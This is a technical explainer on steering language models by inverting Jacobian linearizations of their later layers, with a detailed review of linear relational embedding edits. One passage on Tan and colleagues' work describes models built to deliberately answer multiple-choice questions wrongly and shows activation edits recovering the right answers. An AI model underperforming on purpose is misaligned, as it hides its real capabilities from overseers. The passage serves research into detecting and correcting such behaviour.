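# Computing activation edits by inverting local linear approximations of a model

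## Activation edits and linear approximations of a model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. To do this, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation edit changes one of these lists partway through the computation to change the model's output, and leaves the trained weights unchanged. One way to choose the edit is to approximate the rest of the model as a linear map near its current state, then invert that map to find the change that would produce the desired output.

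### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer in terms of its residual stream, a running total kept for each token position. The total starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their result back to it, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. An activation is the value of the residual stream vector at one layer and one position. Activations have 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model that researchers often experiment on, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

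A single entry of an activation vector doesn't mean much. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is why researchers talk about directions in activation space and rarely about individual entries.

The model's final layer is the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. It multiplies the final activation, after a normalization step that rescales it, to produce one score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so whether "guitar" is more probable than "trumpet" depends only on the difference between their scores.

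Much of this computation is addition and matrix multiplication, but the whole is not linear because the attention weights depend on the activations, the feed-forward part contains a nonlinear function, and normalization removes most information about a vector's length. No single matrix therefore reproduces the model on all inputs, though a matrix may approximate it quite well near one input.

### Changing an activation mid-run

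*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model normally continues with "trumpet". To edit this prediction, one runs the model up to some middle layer, replaces the activation h at the last token of the name with h + δ, and lets the run continue. With a suitable δ, the model predicts "guitar" instead. The later layers at the edited position work from the altered vector, and attention carries the effect forward to "the", where the model makes its prediction. Earlier positions are unaffected because a transformer of this kind never passes information backwards in the text.

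Making an edit requires choosing a layer, one or more positions, a direction and a length. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) define an intervention as any function that maps an activation to a new one, then work with the simplest kind, h ← h + αv, where v is a direction and α a strength. When v is the same for every prompt, it is a steering vector. The δ in the Miles Davis example can instead depend on the specific prompt, layer and desired answer.

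### The Jacobian and the linearization

For a fixed prompt, layer and position, the rest of the model's computation is a function f of the activation h. The output of f can be any later quantity, such as the final activation at the last position, the score of one token, or the scores of the entire vocabulary. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of f. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th entry of the output changes with the j-th entry of h. If h has d entries, J is a d × d matrix when the output is the final activation, and has one row when the output is a single token's score.

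The linearization of f around h is then

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + Jδ.

The first term on the right is the model's output without the edit. The second is the predicted effect of the edit. Doubling the edit doubles this predicted effect, and the predicted effects of two edits add up. For example, the function x² has the value 9 and the slope 6 at x = 3. For a step of 0.1, the linearization predicts 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. For a step of 2, it predicts 21, and the true value is 25. For small steps, the error grows with the square of the step, but only experiments can show what counts as small for a language model.

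Hernandez and colleagues write the same approximation in a reusable form. They expand f around a starting activation s₀ to get f(s) ≈ Js + b, where b = f(s₀) − Js₀. One can apply this affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, to any other activation s without running the later layers.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so its Jacobian at a position is the identity matrix plus the derivative of what it adds. The Jacobian across several layers is the product of the individual layers' Jacobians. Close to the output, few factors remain, so the product tends towards the identity. The crudest linearization therefore sets J equal to the identity, which amounts to applying the unembedding directly to a middle layer's activation, a method known as the logit lens. According to Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language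 Models*, this approximation is reasonable in late layers but degrades in earlier ones, where an actual Jacobian is worth computing.

### Derivatives without the matrix

The computation required depends on how much of J one needs. Automatic differentiation software breaks a computation into elementary operations and applies the derivative rule of each. It has two modes, and the documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, describes both.

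Forward mode starts with an input direction v and carries it through each step of the computation. Where the model computes sin(x), for example, the software also computes cos(x) and multiplies the incoming direction by it. The result is the Jacobian-vector product Jv, which is the effect the linearization predicts for an edit v, and the software obtains it without constructing the matrix J. This takes about three times the arithmetic of an ordinary run, and its memory use does not grow with the depth of the computation.

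Reverse mode runs the model once, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from a weighting u of the outputs to compute the vector-Jacobian product Jᵀu. This again takes about as much arithmetic as three ordinary runs, but memory use grows with depth because of the stored values. If the output is one token's score, a single backward pass gives the derivative of that score with respect to every entry of h. These derivatives form the gradient, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest per unit of length.

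The full matrix has to be computed one column or row at a time. Setting v to a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column of J, and setting u to such a vector gives one row. A Jacobian onto the final activation therefore needs about d passes. Gurnee and colleagues compute it row by row, with one backward pass per output dimension. This is useful because a backward pass from the output to layer 5 also gives the matching row for every layer in between.

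*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's post on the forum LessWrong, gives timings for GPT-2-medium, a small model whose activations have 1,024 entries. On one L4 graphics processor, computing eight output dimensions per pass, one prompt took 22.4 seconds and a hundred prompts took about 40 minutes. That is practical to do once but far too slow to repeat at every token the model generates. Many edits need much less computation. Widening the gap between the scores of "guitar" and "trumpet" takes only one backward pass from the difference of the two scores, while turning the whole final activation into the one that goes with "guitar" requires all d rows.

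### Stretching and shrinking

A Jacobian of this size is unreadable as a table of numbers, and the singular value decomposition is the usual way to see what it does. Picture all edits of length one. In activation space they form a sphere. Multiplying by J turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, long along some axes and nearly flat along others. The decomposition finds these axes. It writes J = UΣVᵀ, where the columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, none of them negative. For each i,

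Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ,

so that a unit step along vᵢ moves the output by σᵢ along uᵢ and in no other direction.

Suppose σ₁ is 5 and σ₂ is 0.1. An edit made of one unit of v₁ and one unit of v₂ changes the output by 5 along u₁ but only 0.1 along u₂. Conversely, changing the output by one unit along u₁ takes an edit of length 0.2, while changing it by one unit along u₂ takes an edit of length 10, which is fifty times as long.

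In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) interpret singular values using dynamical systems theory, treating depth in the network as time. A small disturbance grows as it travels through the layers if its singular value σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1. Over T layers the average growth rate is (1/T) log σ, so a singular value of 5 across twenty layers corresponds to growth of about 8 per cent per layer. Small growth or shrinkage in each layer can therefore stretch some directions far more than others by the last layer.

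### One prompt or many

Strictly, a Jacobian J is specific to the activation h at which it is computed. Changing the prompt changes h and the attention weights, and therefore J. For an edit to one particular run, the Jacobian at that run is the natural choice, since it gives the true local slope. However, it has to be recomputed for each run, and it mixes the model's general response to a direction with its response in that particular prompt.

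Averaging is meant to separate the two. Hernandez and colleagues average J and b over eight examples of a single relation, such as musicians and their instruments. They justify this by assuming that individual examples deviate from a common affine map in ways that cancel, both in value and in slope. Gurnee and colleagues want whatever stays constant across contexts, so they average much more broadly, across a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each, every position in them, and every later position that an activation can influence.

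Ostrow and colleagues object that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of its elements". For example, if one prompt's Jacobian sends v to u and another's sends v to −u, their average sends v to zero, even though both respond strongly to v. Averaging also doesn't preserve singular values, because they are not linear functions of the matrix. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues compared the hundred largest singular values of individual Jacobians with those of the mean Jacobian, and found that the mean Jacobian's values could be far from the individual ones.

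Averaging over more prompts gives a better estimate of the average Jacobian, but it does not make that average fit the prompt someone wants to edit. In the measurements on GPT-2-medium, the sampling error of the averaged Jacobian fell with the square root of the number of prompts, and it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Layer 4 therefore needs about sixteen times as many prompts for the same precision.

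### Two rivals, and the question

The most common way of choosing an edit uses no derivatives. In the difference of means, one collects texts that show a property and texts that lack it or show its opposite, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the second average from the first:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, used the simplest version, a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarizes and follows Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token the model generates. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 synthetic samples of each kind. All of these methods apply the same shift to every activation, whatever its value, as Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026)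 stress in *Kernelized Activation Steering*.

The other competing method is gradient descent, which Bao and colleagues trace to 2022 work by Subramani and others. It freezes the model's weights, starts from a random vector v, and uses a loss that, for instance, falls as the model assigns higher probability to a set of wanted responses. Each step runs the model with v added to its activations, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to v in a backward pass, and moves v slightly downhill, repeating this on further examples. Bao and colleagues train the strength α along with the direction. Each step relies on a linear approximation only over a short distance, and the next pass computes new derivatives at the new point.

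Inverting a linearization is more direct than either. Let Δ be the desired change in the output, such as the change from the final activation that yields "trumpet" to one that yields "guitar". The task is to find the δ that produces Δ when added to h. Under the linearization, δ must satisfy the system of equations Jδ = Δ. This system may have one solution, many or none, and its solutions may be too large for the approximation to hold.

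## Solving for the edit that produces a wanted output

How many solutions the system has depends on how much of the output one tries to control. If t is the wanted change in m chosen outputs, then

Jδ = t

is a system of m equations in d unknowns, the entries of the edit. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model whose activations have 3,584 entries, fixing the scores of four tokens takes four equations. That normally leaves 3,580 independent directions in which one can change the edit without affecting those four scores, at least to first order. These directions make up the null space of J, the set of all vectors n with Jn = 0. Adding any of them to one solution gives another.

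Pearlmutter and Siskind (2026), in *The Mode of Null-A*, extend automatic differentiation to return this whole set of solutions, and they point out that the freedom to choose among them can be used for other purposes. A simpler approach is to take the shortest solution. The linearization error grows with the length of the edit, so the shortest edit is a sensible first guess at the one the approximation describes best.

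### The shortest edit

To find it, minimize ½‖δ‖² subject to Jδ = t. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price to each of the m constraints. With the prices collected in a vector λ, the function to study is

L(δ, λ) = ½‖δ‖² − λᵀ(Jδ − t).

At the minimum the derivative with respect to δ is zero, so δ = Jᵀλ. The edit is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of J, which are the gradients of the m outputs. Putting this back into the constraint gives JJᵀλ = t, hence λ = (JJᵀ)⁻¹t and

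δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹t.

The matrix to invert is only m × m, and its entries are the dot products between the gradients. For four token scores, the calculation requires four backward passes and inverting a 4 × 4 matrix.

δ is the shortest solution. Any other solution has the form δ + n with Jn = 0, and n is perpendicular to δ because δᵀn = λᵀJn = 0. By Pythagoras, ‖δ + n‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖n‖², so adding n lengthens the edit.

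*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) traces the formula to robot arms with more joints than their task needs, where infinitely many movements of the joints give the hand the same velocity. In 1969, Whitney chose among these movements with a pseudo-inverse of the arm's Jacobian. In 1977, Liégeois added movement in the null space to reduce a second objective function.

### When no exact solution exists

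The derivation assumes that JJᵀ has an inverse, which fails when the gradients are linearly dependent. They must be if there are more outputs than entries in the activation. Some changes t are then out of reach for any edit. The pseudo-inverse J⁺ covers these cases too. In terms of the singular value decomposition,

J⁺ = Σᵢ (1/σᵢ) vᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the nonzero singular values. To apply it, one splits t into components along the output directions uᵢ and discards any part that lies outside them, since no edit can produce it. Each remaining component, divided by σᵢ, gives the distance to move along vᵢ. The result brings Jδ as close to t as possible in the least-squares sense, and is the shortest edit that does so. If the rows of J are independent, J⁺ equals Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹.

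Suppose two scores both have the gradient (1, 0), and the aim is to raise one by 1 while leaving the other alone. This is impossible because every edit changes both scores by the same amount. The pseudo-inverse returns the edit (0.5, 0), which raises each score by 0.5, so each misses its target by 0.5. Nearly impossible requests are a bigger problem because dividing by a very small singular value σᵢ produces a very large edit. Practical methods therefore modify the inverse before using it.

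### One score: the inverse is the gradient

With a single output, J has one row, the transpose of the gradient q, and JJᵀ is just the number ‖q‖². The formula becomes

δ = tq/‖q‖².

This edit points along the gradient, so inverting the linearization determines only its length. If the gap between the scores of "guitar" and "trumpet" has a gradient of length 2, raising the gap by 6 takes a step of length 3. Adding a gradient direction to an activation to raise one score is therefore the same edit, except that its length may differ.

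Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, use a Lagrange multiplier to derive this edit for moving a model between utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties. They extract one direction for each ethical framework and score an activation by its projection onto each. A user sets target weights for the softmax of the two scores, say 0.8 for utilitarianism and 0.2 for deontology. Since the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, the only constraint is that the deontological score minus the utilitarian one must equal log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If a is the deontological direction minus the utilitarian one, and b is the change needed in this difference, the edit is δ = ba/‖a‖².

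The two scores here are projections of the edited activation itself, so the edit meets its target exactly. Its effect on the later layers is less predictable. Yuan and colleagues combined the edit with a step that blocks some pathways serving the unwanted framework, and compared the probabilities of the two frameworks' names as the model's next word. With equal weights, utilitarianism should have received half of their combined probability, but it received about 57 per cent in a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 70 per cent in Yi-1.5-6B-Chat.

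Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same formula earlier, in *DeepFool* (2015), to look for the smallest change to an image that changes a classifier's label for it. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the method for a classifier f whose sign decides between two labels. Each step linearizes f at the current image x and moves the image by −f(x)w/‖w‖², where w is the gradient of f at x.

### Several scores: the two part ways

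In a simple example, an activation has only two entries. Score A has the gradient (1, 0), and score B, which we are not trying to change, has the gradient (0.8, 0.6). The shortest edit that raises A by 1 is the gradient step (1, 0), which also raises B by 0.8.

Holding B fixed adds a second equation. A rises by 1 only if δ₁ = 1, and B then stays fixed only if 0.8 + 0.6δ₂ = 0, so δ₂ is −1.33. The edit is now (1, −1.33), with a length of 1.67. The general formula gives the same edit as 2.78 times A's gradient minus 2.22 times B's gradient. The first term alone would raise A by 2.78. The second cancels the change in B and reduces the rise in A to 1.

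The extra length depends on how similar the gradients are. If both have length one and their dot product is c, the edit that raises A by 1 and holds B fixed has length 1/√(1 − c²). This length is 1.67 when c = 0.8 and 7.1 when c = 0.99. When c = 0, the gradient step does not change B, so the two edits are the same.

With many outputs, the counterpart of a gradient step is Jᵀt, which adds up the outputs' gradients in proportion to the wanted changes and ignores any overlap between the gradients. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) calls the difference between Jᵀ and J⁺ the "adjoint-inverse gap" and notes that it disappears only when every nonzero singular value is one. The two differ because Jᵀ multiplies the component of t along uᵢ by σᵢ, while J⁺ divides it by σᵢ. With the earlier singular values of 5 and 0.1 and equal components of t, the transpose moves fifty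 times as far along the strong direction as along the weak one, while the pseudo-inverse moves fifty times as far along the weak direction.

Repeated gradient steps can close this gap. Tan and colleagues compare their method with gradient descent on the squared error of the scores, where each step is an inverse step with J⁺ replaced by a multiple of Jᵀ. If the model were exactly linear, small enough steps from a zero edit would converge to the shortest solution, because every step is a weighted sum of the rows of J. But progress would be much slower along directions with small singular values. A step size that closes the gap in one step along the direction with singular value 5 would close only 0.04 per cent of the remaining gap per step along the direction with singular value 0.1.

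The inverse and the gradient can also differ for a single score if we measure the size of an edit by something other than its length. *FishBack* (2026), for example, uses the estimated change in the model's whole output distribution.

Trying to prevent every measurable side effect of an edit can backfire, and *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes a case. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an activation as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once and some have a recognizable meaning. The researchers fitted a linear map from a steering vector to its effects on these features, then used the map to compute steering vectors in two ways. The first solved for the vector with the map's pseudo-inverse. The second, their own method, took only the map's column for the target feature, which is the gradient of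 that feature's predicted activation, and subtracted a correction built from the map's constant term.

The column method scored higher on all nine steering goals, averaging 0.36 against 0.12. For steering towards London, the scores were 0.54 and 0.07. Because of the correction, these results don't cleanly compare the gradient with the inverse. Still, they suggest that the mathematically obvious solution to a fitted linear system may steer poorly.

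### What to put in the target

The formula leaves open which outputs to control, and published methods differ a good deal here.

Hernandez and colleagues choose an edit to produce a full final activation. To turn "trumpet" into "guitar", they take the final activation o′ from the same phrase about Cat Stevens, which the model completes with "guitar", and subtract the original final activation o. The edit is W⁻¹(o′ − o), where W is their averaged Jacobian. This solves d equations in d unknowns, so if W is invertible, there is exactly one solution and no shorter edit to choose. The edit has to put "guitar" above "trumpet" and also reproduce every other difference between the two final activations, including any that have nothing to do with instruments. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues use a low-rank inverse.

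**Targeting only a few token scores** constrains the edit much less. Tan and colleagues do this with models that deliberately answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, either because the prompt instructs them to or because of fine-tuning. For each question with a known answer, the target leaves the scores of the three wrong letters unchanged and puts the score of the right letter 5 above the highest of them, which gives four equations. To find one vector that works for several questions, they stack the questions' Jacobians. Forty questions give 160 equations, which still leaves 3,424 free directions in Qwen2.5-7B. They divide the change in scores into 40 small steps and compute a new Jacobian at each. With the full pseudo-inverse, all the answer scores ended within 0.5 of their targets in 179 of 180 sets of four or more questions.

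This fails at the model's last layer because there are too few independent gradients. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after that layer, so each question's Jacobian combines the same four unembedding rows with one question-specific direction from the normalization. Forty questions therefore supply at most 44 independent rows for 160 equations. In Tan and colleagues' runs with four or more questions, no question reached its targets at this layer.

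An edit that reaches the target scores on one question also may not work on others, since it can raise the score of "B" without making the model answer correctly. In one fine-tuned model, a vector fitted to a single question led the model to give that question's letter on 65 of 100 new questions. Fitting one vector to many questions prevents this, because their correct letters differ. On two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, separate vectors for each of 40 questions gave at most 27 per cent accuracy on new questions. A shared vector, computed with an inverse that keeps only five singular directions, gave at least 93 per cent.

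The target can also be **a direction already known at a later layer**. Suppose adding a vector z at layer 20 has a useful effect, and we want the same effect from an edit at layer 10. Let J now be the Jacobian from layer 10 to layer 20. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) give a general rule for moving directions between layers, which is to multiply by the Jacobian to move a direction forward and by its pseudo-inverse to move it back. J⁺z is the shortest edit at layer 10 that J maps to z, or as close to z as J allows. Their experiments compare kinds of direction, not ways of moving them, so they offer little evidence on how well the backward rule works.

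Target propagation trains networks by sending wanted activations backwards through the layers. It has the same problem at the output layer, which maps a wide activation to a few outputs. *Trust Your Targets* (2026) uses the singular value decomposition to separate the directions that reach the output from those the layer maps to zero, and adds the lost directions to the output. Requiring no change along these added directions again gives the pseudo-inverse solution.

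Some methods map directions back to an earlier layer with the Jacobian's transpose instead of its pseudo-inverse. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), following Gurnee and colleagues, defines a token's direction at an earlier layer as Jᵀu/‖Jᵀu‖, where u is the token's row of the unembedding and J is an averaged Jacobian. The two methods give different results in the example with scores A and B if we treat its 2 × 2 Jacobian as the map between two layers. When the target direction at the later layer is (1, 0), the transpose gives the edit (1, 0), which becomes (1, 0.8) at that layer. The pseudo-inverse gives (1, −1.33), which becomes (1, 0).

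Whether to use the transposed Jacobian or its pseudo-inverse depends on what the later direction represents. The dot product of an unembedding row with the final activation gives a token's score, apart from the effect of the final normalization. With the same caveat, multiplying that row by the transposed Jacobian of the run gives the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which a small edit raises the score most. A steering vector is a change to the later activation, so finding an earlier edit that reproduces it requires the pseudo-inverse.

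## Inverting the map from a subject to its attribute

The Miles Davis example comes from the first detailed attempt to linearize part of a language model and invert the result. Hernandez and colleagues were studying how models store facts, and they used edits to test their explanation. If a linear map describes how the model gets from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet", edits computed from its inverse should change the model's answer as intended.

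### Relations as matrices

Researchers represented relations as matrices before transformers existed. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) describes a system trained on facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Alberto has-father Pietro". The system learned a vector for each person and a linear map for each relation, so that applying the has-father map to Alberto's vector should give Pietro's. The aim was to infer facts missing from the data. For example, if Pietro is Alberto's father and Giovanni is Pietro's brother, the system should infer that Giovanni is Alberto's uncle.

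Hernandez and colleagues looked for such maps in models not trained to contain them. Earlier research suggested that a transformer's first layers collect facts about a name at the name's last token. By about halfway through the model, the activation at "Davis" would hold his instrument, his birthplace and much else, and later layers would extract the fact needed to complete the prompt. If this extraction is close to linear, a single matrix and constant should work for every musician. Hernandez and colleagues call this affine map a linear relational embedding (LRE), although the original LRE had no constant.

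A small theoretical model shows why editing one activation might change one fact. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on invented facts. Each subject's vector came out as approximately a sum of vectors, one for each of its attributes, and the feed-forward part selected the attribute that the relation specified. The selection didn't depend on the particular facts, so with suitable new subject vectors, the same feed-forward part could answer questions about a new set of facts without retraining. In a model like this, subtracting the trumpet vector from a musician's vector and adding the guitar vector would change the musician's instrument. Large models are messier, but an LRE edit relies on something similar being roughly true of them.

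### From trumpet to guitar, step by step

Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" after some chosen layer, and let o be the final activation at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". To estimate the averaged Jacobian W and constant b, Hernandez and colleagues ran the model on eight musicians, each time with the other seven placed in the prompt as completed examples. These examples make it more likely that the model names an instrument and doesn't continue in some other way. The fitted map is

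o ≈ βWs + b,

where β is a correction for slopes that come out too shallow, set once per model.

Now let s′ and o′ be the corresponding activations for Cat Stevens, whom the model associates with the guitar. If the map fits both musicians, subtracting one equation from the other gives

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s).

The constant b has cancelled. Solving for the difference between the two subjects gives (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o), but Hernandez and colleagues found that edits needed to be larger to work well, so they dropped the factor 1/β. They also replaced the inverse with a low-rank inverse W†, which leaves

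Δs = W†(o′ − o).

In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, β is 2.25, so the edit is 2.25 times as long as the fitted map implies. For the instrument relation, the edit was made after layer 9, using an inverse that kept 198 of the 4,096 singular directions. The edit counted as a success if "guitar" became the model's top prediction.

Edit success is the share of edits that succeed, which the LRE papers call causality. Hernandez and colleagues also tested the map in the forward direction. They measured its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's, whether or not the model's token is factually correct.

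### Forty-seven relations

The dataset covers 47 relations and about 11,000 subject–object pairs. Most relations are factual, such as a company's headquarters. The others concern common sense (the color of a fruit), word forms (the past tense of a verb) and social bias (the gender a model associates with an occupation). The tests used only pairs that the model already completed correctly, which for GPT-J was about half. For one relation, GPT-J completed too few pairs correctly for a map to be fitted, leaving 46. Hernandez and colleagues repeated each measurement 24 times with different sets of eight examples, and also ran the tests on GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B.

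In the forward direction, faithfulness averaged 59 per cent and exceeded 60 per cent for almost half the relations. The LRE agreed with the model more often than several simpler maps, including the logit lens, a map that added a fixed vector to s, and a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples. The regression was at a serious disadvantage because eight pairs of activations barely constrain a matrix with almost 17 million entries, whereas each Jacobian supplies a slope in every direction. Applying the LRE method to the subject's embedding, before any layer had added to it, also worked less well, as one would expect if the early layers collect the facts.

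The map can sometimes recover a fact that the model fails to state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked for the sentence a third time. The model gave the true answer for only 2 per cent of the 11,891 prompts, while the LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first for 54 per cent.

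The edits worked more often than the forward predictions. Edit success averaged 0.81 on GPT-J and was above 0.9 for just over half the relations. The table gives some of the GPT-J results from Hernandez and colleagues, with the number of different answers each relation has in the dataset.

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
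| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person to professional sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| City to country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Relations with high faithfulness also tended to have high edit success. The correlation between the two across relations was 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2-XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B.

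### Comparison with pasting in the other subject

An edit can fail because Δs is a poor estimate of s′ − s, or because changing a single activation isn't enough to change the answer. To distinguish these causes, Hernandez and colleagues ran an oracle test that replaces s with the real s′, the activation from the Cat Stevens prompt. A perfect LRE's edit should do about as well as this replacement.

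The edit came close to the oracle, and for the relations they plotted layer by layer, its success rose and fell with the oracle's. They also tried replacing s with the final activation o′ itself, or with the unembedding row for "guitar". Both gave different results from the edit, so the edit is not just inserting the word "guitar" at a middle layer.

In this setup, however, the edit has no clear advantage over pasting as a practical way to change an answer. Computing it requires o′, which comes from running the model on Cat Stevens, and the same run also produces s′. Any advantage would have to come from selectivity. Pasting in s′ replaces everything the activation holds about Miles Davis, including his birthplace, whereas the LRE edit moves only within 198 of the 4,096 dimensions and could in principle leave other facts about him intact. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure whether it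 does.

### Why an edit can work when the map predicts badly

For 44 of the 46 relations, edit success was higher than faithfulness. In the currency relation, for example, the map reproduced the model's answer for 58 per cent of countries, but edits based on it succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

Part of the explanation is that the constant b cancels. An error in b shifts every forward prediction by the same vector, which may be enough to make the wrong token the top prediction. The edit never uses b, because it takes both o and o′ from real runs of the model. This matters because b can easily dominate the forward map. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, note that without the slope correction the map gives much the same answer for every subject.

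Editing is also easier than forward prediction, which has to find the answer in s and rank it above every other token in the vocabulary. For an edit, the experimenter supplies the answer in o′, and the matrix only has to provide a direction that leads towards it. The model's actual later layers then process the edited activation and may turn a rough representation of a guitarist into a confident prediction of "guitar". This would explain how faithfulness can be 6 per cent for company CEOs while edit success is 31 per cent.

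The comparison also favors edits because Hernandez and colleagues searched over a grid of layers and ranks for each relation and kept the combination with the highest edit success. Someone who fixed the layer and rank in advance should expect lower scores. Choosing the settings for faithfulness instead reduced the correlation between the two measures from 0.84 to 0.74.

For constellations, by contrast, faithfulness (0.41) is higher than edit success (0.27). A map can therefore predict a fair share of the model's answers without being useful for changing them.

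### Why later layers are harder to edit

The layers selected for GPT-J were all among the first eleven of its 28, and for two relations the best place to edit was the embedding. Later edits worked less well, even at layers where the map still predicted the model's answers.

Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to leakage through attention. Suppose the edit comes after layer 15. In the first 15 layers, the positions of "plays" and "the" have already attended to the unedited activations at "Davis", so they may already carry information about the trumpet. Editing the activation at "Davis" afterwards doesn't remove that information. The edit also leaves the activation at "Miles" unchanged, and later positions can still attend to it. The later the edit, the more information about the original subject has already spread to other positions. The oracle weakened at similar layers, which suggests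 that the problem comes from changing only one activation, not from the linear approximation.

The forward map also fails past some layer. For the sport that an athlete plays, faithfulness was high from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then collapsed. One possible reason is that the activation at the end of a name holds facts about the person but is also used to predict the next word, here "plays", and in late layers information about the next word may displace those facts. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by removing the words of the relation, so that "basketball" came directly after "LeBron James". The sport was then itself the next word, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

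### How much a success counts for

Both measures use only the first token of an answer. This is harmless for 26 of the relations, since no two answers in the dataset begin with the same token. But under GPT-J's tokenizer, only 37 of the 69 university names and about 40 per cent of the names of mothers and fathers have a unique first token. Since many university names begin with "University of", the model can appear to give the target answer when it would have named a different university. The edit success of 0.91 for universities is therefore hard to interpret.

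Rohweder and colleagues had a worse version of this problem when they fitted LREs on OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model. Two relations, for presidents' birth years and election years, at first reached a perfect faithfulness of 1.00. The tokenizer splits off the space before a number, so the map and the model both predicted that space instead of the year. After they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

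Hernandez and colleagues judged the text that follows an edit only by reading samples of it. GPT-J normally continues "Siri was created by" with Apple, but after an edit towards Google it wrote that Siri had become a huge success within Google Maps. Another edit made it say that the past tense of "close" is "walked". The sentences are fluent, and the first builds sensibly on the new fact, but a few samples aren't enough to estimate how often an edit damages the rest of the output.

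### Which relations are linear

The relations that fail most clearly have the names of people or companies as answers. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, so it has the information, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reached more than 6 per cent faithfulness. They suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at one layer. The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because superlatives have 79 different answers and work almost perfectly, while the evolved forms of Pokémon have 44 and reach an edit success of only 0.25.

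Word forms are the best case for linear maps. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested an adapted set of word analogies on GPT-J, including 14 relations between word forms, such as plurals and verb endings. On these, the full LRE reached 95 per cent faithfulness, and the matrix alone, without the constant, reached 90 per cent. On the other relations, which covered general knowledge and word meaning, the figures were 61 and 40 per cent. The results for Llama-7B were similar. In four other languages, the matrix gave the right plural 68 per cent of the time with the constant and 56 per cent without it. For the colors of things, the figures were 70 and 19 per cent.

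This should matter for editing, because an edit uses only the matrix. Where the constant contributes most of the approximation's output, high faithfulness is weaker evidence that the inverse will be useful. But Xia and Kalita didn't test any edits and relied on the earlier correlation between faithfulness and edit success. The best evidence on editing word forms still comes from Hernandez and colleagues, whose edit success on GPT-J was 0.94 or higher for comparatives, superlatives and past tenses.

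Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, repeated the edit test with two dozen of the factual relations on GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data is public. They also counted how often each subject appeared near its object in that data. Across relations, this count correlated with edit success at 0.82. Average edit success was above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held at every stage of training they checked.

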